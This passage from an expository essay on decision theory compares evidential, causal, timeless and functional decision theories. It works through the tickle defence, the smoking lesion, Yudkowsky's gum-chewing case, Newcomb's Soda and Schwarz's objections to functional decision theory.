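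Neal (2026) answers both arguments in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He responds to Ahmed by describing a world in which everyone knows about the lesion and wants to smoke, and interviews find no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. The correlation could then arise only because people with the lesion tend to use a decision rule that recommends smoking. He points out that Eells's argument works only if nobody makes mistakes about decision theory. The long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many people do make such mistakes, and can persist in them for decades despite careful thought.

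In Neal's world no tickle comes before the decision, so EDT seems to recommend not smoking, while CDT recommends smoking. Neal sides with CDT. He asks us to imagine noticing that people who seem rational to us get cancer more often than people who seem irrational. We would hardly expect to protect ourselves by doing something we considered irrational. Neal admits that his story is implausible, though not much more so than the usual lesion story.

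In a similar story about Solomon, every king reads the same books and wants the same things, but uncharismatic kings are more inclined to reason causally. This is compatible with the four facts Solomon learned from his reading. Gibbard and Harper can therefore restore their counterexample by specifying that charisma affects a king's choice through his reasoning. The tickle defence protects EDT only when charisma affects the choice mainly through his desires.

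### The cost to one-boxers

Many people are drawn to EDT because it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The tickle defence's own proponents say it makes EDT recommend taking both. Khan notes that Eells's argument leads to two-boxing, and Huttegger counts the same result as a success. According to a comment on the Solomon post, the agent looks inward to see whether he is a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and infers from this whether the million is there. He is then like someone who can see into both boxes, and EDT advises such a person to take both. The post's author wondered what the point of avoiding CDT was if EDT also led to two-boxing.

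A one-boxer could try to accept the defence for Solomon and reject it for Newcomb's problem. The post's author pointed out that the predictor forecasts the agent's final decision, so an early inclination need not screen off that decision from the contents of the box. EDT recommends taking one box if doing so, rather than taking both, would raise the probability of the million by more than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. The corresponding threshold for Solomon is one sixth. A very small correlation left over after introspection would therefore be enough for one-boxing but far too small to make Solomon abstain.

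Huttegger allows that the defence can fail if the agent believes that the predictor knows more than he does about how he decides. Huttegger says such an agent does not regard himself as acting "with integrity", which means choosing purely on the basis of one's beliefs, desires and accepted decision rule. He does not think this belief is plainly irrational, but he considers it uncomfortable for an agent to hold.

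### Accepting that Solomon should abstain

Other evidentialists reject the tickle defence. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an online essay, objects that it "changes the game". The essay discusses a medical version of Solomon's problem in which a gene replaces charisma. In the original problem, the gene leads people to choose a certain act, whereas the tickle defence supposes that it gives them an urge they can notice beforehand. Without a noticeable urge, the act itself is the evidence of whether the agent has the gene, and the essay argues that an agent should sometimes choose the act that is the better sign.

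Whether he should do so depends on the people in whom researchers observed the correlation. Suppose the kings in Solomon's books knew nothing about charisma and revolts. Those who abstained had little inclination to send, and their weak inclination was a sign of charisma. If Solomon abstains because he has read about them, his restraint is not a sign of charisma. The essay compares him to a patient who gives the hospital a wrong address so that no bad biopsy result can reach her. She could then learn nothing about her health from the absence of a letter. In this case EDT recommends sending even without a tickle.

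But if the correlation held even among kings who had read the same books and reasoned about the same choice, Solomon has no reason to think he is an exception. By the essay's reasoning, he should then abstain. The evidence is weaker in intermediate cases, where some of the kings knew a little about the correlation.

To make this advice more attractive, the essay describes a game with two buttons. A perfect predictor announces that everyone who presses A has a gene for living to 100, and that everyone who presses B has a gene that causes death from cancer at about 40. According to the essay, anyone who wants a long life should press A, even if that means giving something up, and anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should agree. Players "choose" their genes only in the sense of doing something compatible with a good past and incompatible with a bad one, and the essay does not claim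 that pressing a button alters anyone's genes.

One commenter thought the second group of kings, who reason as Solomon does, was close to a contradiction. If many subjects followed EDT or CDT, the theory would settle their choices, and the correlation with the hidden cause would disappear. The essay's author replied that the hidden cause might influence which theory people find convincing. Neal's lesion works this way, so he and the author largely agree about when EDT advises people to give up a harmless pleasure for good news. The author recommends taking that advice, while Neal thinks knowing what causes what is a good reason to ignore it.

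## The gum-chewer in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory

EDT recommends that one take one box and that Solomon abstain, while CDT recommends that one take both boxes and that Solomon send. Many people would like to take one box and still advise Solomon to send. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argued that they can do so consistently. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if fixing the output of the abstract computation that its decision process carries out.

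Yudkowsky replaced the king with a person deciding whether to chew gum. He noted that in real life, we think deeds like Solomon's might affect revolts. The common alternative, in which a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, has a similar drawback, because smoking does cause cancer. He wanted an example on which readers had no prior opinion, because psychologists have found that people often judge a syllogism by whether its conclusion fits common sense.

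Yudkowsky still called the whole class "Solomon's Problem", which he thought was its most common name. Some people use that name, but philosophers more often say "medical Newcomb problem", and smoking is the standard example. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems* calls medical Newcomb problems the most famous of the realistic cases and illustrates them with the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky had switched to "smoking lesion" by 2017.

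### The gum and the gene

In the story, a study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 per cent of people who don't. A second study finds that most gum-chewers have a gene called CGTA, and gives separate death rates for people with and without it:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
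| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, and a test-tube experiment shows that the saliva it produces can kill the bacteria that cause the abscesses. The researchers suggest that carriers of the gene are very prone to abscesses and have evolved a tendency, through natural selection, to chew gum as protection.

The figures in the two studies are inconsistent. The death rate for all chewers is an average of the rates for chewers with and without the gene, so it must lie between 8 and 89 per cent, and 90 is too high. The rate for non-chewers must lie between 11 and 99 per cent, so 10 is too low. We can repair the story by keeping the table and changing the overall rates. Suppose that 95 per cent of chewers and 5 per cent of non-chewers carry the gene:

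Chewers: 0.95 × 89 + 0.05 × 8 ≈ 85

Non-chewers: 0.05 × 99 + 0.95 × 11 ≈ 15

EDT compares these two rates and recommends avoiding gum. CDT uses the same probability of having the gene for both acts. If half the population carries it, the comparison is:

Chew: 0.5 × 89 + 0.5 × 8 = 48.5

Don't chew: 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 11 = 55

CDT therefore recommends chewing gum, however common the gene is, because gum lowers the risk by 10 percentage points for carriers and by 3 for everyone else.

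Sending for the woman has no effect on whether Solomon faces a revolt, but chewing gum protects against abscesses even though it is also a sign of them. This makes EDT's advice look even worse, because the gum-chewer would give up protection against abscesses to get good news about them, while Solomon would give up only a pleasure for good news about his throne.

### Nozick's challenge

Nozick's 1969 article on Newcomb's problem also described cases like this one, in which following the dominance principle seems clearly right. He asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from these cases in a way that justifies ignoring the principle.

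Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but he warned other two-boxers not to claim victory if nobody could explain why one case is clear and the other is not. A two-boxer who uses the clear case to settle the unclear one must give this explanation. That includes Gibbard and Harper, who said that the two cases have the same structure. According to Yudkowsky, most two-boxers who have discussed the apparent difference explain it as a psychological illusion.

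Yudkowsky's first answer concerns binding resolutions. Suppose a person could make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor examined him. A causal agent would resolve to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to put the million in that box. But he would have no reason to resolve not to chew gum, because that would raise his risk of dying without changing his genes.

Timing might explain this, since the resolution comes before the prediction but long after the agent inherits his genes. Yudkowsky's next example, Newcomb's Soda, removes that difference. Subjects in a trial will each drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drinks the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Ninety per cent of those who chose each flavour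 had drunk the matching soda.

Once a subject has drunk the soda, V is $900,000 for eating chocolate and $101,000 for eating vanilla. Beforehand, a binding choice of flavour is no evidence about which soda he will get, so V is $500,000 for chocolate and $501,000 for vanilla. An evidential agent would therefore bind himself to vanilla beforehand if he could, but would eat chocolate if he had to decide after drinking the soda. Even before he gets a soda, binding himself to chocolate would not help him win the million, because the sodas are assigned at random, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to what the agent is going to do.

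Yudkowsky put Newcomb's problem and the soda problem to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem, using the same sums and 90 per cent reliability in each. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla. Nozick had suggested in 1993 that people give some weight to both kinds of expected utility, and take one box because the million is so much larger than the thousand. This cannot explain why three friends took one box but chose vanilla, because the difference between the sums is just as large in the soda problem. The sample is tiny, but the answers show that someone can take one box without reasoning like an evidentialist.

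Causal theorists can accept all of this. They agree that an agent should bind himself early if he can, but deny that this settles what he should do after the prediction, when his choice can no longer affect what is in the box. Yudkowsky replies that a person who takes one box gets the same result whether he decided yesterday or a moment ago, so a good theory should recommend the same choice at both times. He makes the same objection to EDT in the soda case. These objections are a reason to look for a theory whose recommendations don't change over time, but they don't yet supply one.

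EDT with the tickle defence also recommends chewing gum. Yudkowsky considers the defence mainly to show that it isn't enough, since Eells's version also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who used the defence for the gum problem but not for Newcomb's would need a reason for treating them differently, which is what Nozick asked for.

### Adding computations to causal diagrams

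TDT extends the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. To find out what an act would cause, we cut the arrows leading into its node, set the node to the value we are considering, and recalculate everything downstream. In the gum case, we cut the arrow from the gene to chewing, so the probability of having the gene stays at one half. This gives CDT's figures of 48.5 and 55.

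Yudkowsky's first addition is a way to represent uncertainty about calculations. Imagine two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every component of both but haven't worked out the answer, and you know only that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. You would think the two answers equally likely but be sure that the screens would agree. An ordinary causal diagram cannot represent this. Once you know the full physical state of both machines, it treats any remaining uncertainty about one screen as independent of the other, which implies an even chance that they will disagree. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node only represents how our uncertainty about one screen is connected with our uncertainty about the other, and he does not mean that an abstract number acts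 on the circuits.

His second addition is to represent the agent's own decision as the result of a computation. TDT tells the agent to choose the output A that maximizes

Σ P(O | this computation outputs A) × D(O)

This is the formula for V with a different condition, which covers every place where the same computation runs. (Yudkowsky planned some refinements but did not give a full formal statement.)

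### The diagram for Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky's example is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy to see what it chooses, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m.

The diagram has nodes for Andy at 7, the simulated Andy, Andy at 8 and the contents of the box. Arrows run from Andy at 7 to the simulated Andy and to Andy at 8, and from the simulated Andy to the box. A fifth node, for the output of the computation that the simulated Andy and Andy at 8 both carry out, has an arrow to each of them.

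CDT cuts the arrows into Andy at 8. The contents of the box then stay the same whatever he does, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. TDT sets the fifth node instead. If the output is "one box", both Andys take one box, so the box contains $1,000,000 and Andy gets it. If the output is "both boxes", he gets $1,000. TDT recommends taking one box. Yudkowsky compares the causal theorist, who imagines Andy choosing differently from his simulation, to someone who imagines the two calculators giving different answers.

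A predictor need not run an exact copy of the computation. When the prediction is imperfect, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and assigns a probability to that arrow. TDT then gives each choice the same value as V does.

### The diagram for the gum case

The gum case has no predictor, so Yudkowsky first asks how the correlation between chewing gum and carrying the gene could last. If everyone followed CDT, or EDT with the tickle defence, everyone who had read the second study would chew gum, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. He therefore imagines a world in which people without the gene follow EDT without the tickle defence, while carriers, including a man called Louie, follow some other procedure.

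This diagram also has five nodes. CGTA is the gene, T is throat abscesses, and A is whether a person chews gum. E is the output of the evidential procedure, and X is the output of the procedure that carriers follow. The gene has arrows to T and A, and both E and X have arrows to A. The gene works like a switch: A takes its value from E in people without the gene, and from X in carriers. There must also be an arrow from A to T, because gum is protective. (Yudkowsky remarks at one point that gum and abscesses are independent once we know whether a person has the gene, but his table contradicts this.)

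No arrow connects the gene and X. The gene determines which computation a person carries out, but it doesn't affect the result of that computation, and the result doesn't affect who has the gene.

Suppose Louie follows TDT and thinks it equally likely that he does and doesn't have the gene. His risk of death is then:

X is "chew": 0.5 × 89 + 0.5 × 11 = 50

X is "avoid": 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 11 = 55

TDT recommends chewing. The gain is 5 points, compared with 6.5 under CDT, because X affects what Louie does only if he is a carrier. If he isn't, E controls his act and he avoids gum regardless of X.

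According to EDT, if Louie avoided gum, he would probably not have the gene. Yudkowsky thinks this is wrong because it assumes that other carriers, who run the same computation, would still chew gum if Louie avoided it. If the computation's output were "avoid", all carriers would avoid gum, so avoiding it would not be a sign of lacking the gene.

This story is a problem for EDT only if people don't know how they themselves reason, as proponents of the tickle defence would expect. An evidentialist who knew that he was one would infer that he lacked the gene. His risk would then be 8 per cent with gum and 11 per cent without it, so chewing would also be the right choice under EDT.

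### A gene or trait that shapes the reasoning

The tickle defence fails if charisma affects a king's choice through his reasoning rather than his desires. TDT does better here, since Louie's gene also works through his reasoning. The gene makes its carriers prone to abscesses whatever their decision procedure recommends, so they may as well chew the gum. The same applies to Solomon if uncharismatic kings reason in a distinctive way. If that way of reasoning had led them to abstain, they would still have had their ignoble bearing and faced the same revolts, but without having the woman.

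TDT's answer changes if the revolts respond to the king's reasoning. Suppose a king's bearing reveals how he would decide, and his subjects rebel against the sort of king who would send for another man's wife. The subjects are then predicting his decision, and TDT would tell Solomon to abstain. Gibbard and Harper's story seems to exclude this, because an uncharismatic king has an ignoble bearing no matter how he behaves.

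The online post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a case that is harder to classify. In it, a study has found a gene in most two-boxers but in no one-boxers. Omega, the predictor, looks at a person's DNA instead of simulating him, and puts the million in the opaque box only if he lacks the gene. The case resembles Newcomb's problem, but it also resembles the gum case, with the second box in place of the gum and an empty opaque box in place of the abscess.

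TDT's recommendation depends on how Omega chose the gene. If Omega looks for a particular stretch of DNA, and would have done so whatever its carriers decided, the output of their computation makes no difference to what is in the box, so TDT recommends taking both boxes. But if Omega looks for whichever gene goes with taking both boxes, it would not have been looking for the carriers' gene had their decision procedure recommended one box, so TDT recommends taking one. Chewing gum therefore still differs from Newcomb's problem when a gene shapes the decision procedure, provided that the gene's harmful effect does not depend on what the procedure recommends.

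Some evidentialists see no need for this distinction. Another online post, *Did EDT get it right all along?*, argues that one-boxing is correct in medical Newcomb problems too. Someone who agrees can answer Nozick that the two kinds of case have no relevant difference and that dominance is a bad guide in both.

### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) developed these ideas into a successor to TDT. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats his decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two things "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it, as the two calculators do. The predictor's forecast depends in this way on the agent's decision function because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, whereas a lesion that causes cancer contains no such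 model.

In their version of the smoking lesion, 99 per cent of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1 per cent of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. They show that, for an evidential or causal agent, changing only the labels turns the model of Newcomb's problem into a model of this one. For example, "two-boxer" becomes "has the lesion" and "the box is empty" becomes "dead". This is an exact form of Gibbard and Harper's claim that the cases share a structure.

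An agent who follows FDT needs different diagrams for Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from her decision function to both her act and the prediction. In the smoking problem, an arrow leads from the function to her act, but none leads from it to the cancer. The lesion determines whether she likes smoking or slightly dislikes it, and so which of two decision functions controls what she does. She can't tell which function she has. If the probability of the lesion is p, smoking is better by p × $1,000, because the function of an agent who likes smoking controls her act only if she has the lesion. The reasoning is the same as Louie's.

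Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the smoking problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. As in Louie's world, the correlation could last only if an evidential agent lived among people who reason differently from her. She would also have to be unaware of this difference and of her own desires.

They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help EDT. A woman hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so under EDT she should pay. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and under both CDT and FDT she should refuse. The objection to EDT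 is the same as in Solomon's case, but the tickle defence doesn't answer it here.

### Schwarz's objection

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory (FDT) mainly because its followers do better. They get more than causal agents in Newcomb's problem and more than evidential agents in the smoking problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He objects that whether FDT's followers do better depends on how we measure success and on what world they live in.

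If both boxes are transparent and an agent can see the million, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both, as CDT recommends. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count their greater chance of finding the million there. Schwarz agrees that this can matter, for instance to an engineer who wants to build a successful agent. But the engineer would avoid FDT in a world where someone punished its followers. Schwarz thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, though he admits he can't prove this.

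He also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable and has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so FDT tells him to have children. Followers of FDT in his position have much worse lives than followers of CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If it is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it is subjunctive, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He concludes that there is no neutral standard by which FDT always wins.

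The gum case supports him. With the repaired figures, about 85 per cent of non-chewers escape a fatal abscess, compared with about 15 per cent of chewers. A one-boxer who points to the rich one-boxers has to explain why these healthy non-chewers don't count in favour of avoiding gum. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that avoiding gum would not have rid anyone of the gene, whereas being predictably disposed to take one box would have made a two-boxer rich. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on their account of what depends on a decision, so the wealth of one-boxers cannot be independent evidence for that account.

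Schwarz's other main worry is that FDT asks an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible, that is, that a function has an output it does not have. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, so the agent could conclude both that the box would be full and that it would be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved claims, some of which must be false. But they accept that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such suppositions, or a general method for finding what depends on a decision function. For now, an agent who follows FDT must already have a diagram showing that the prediction depends on her decision function and the cancer does not.
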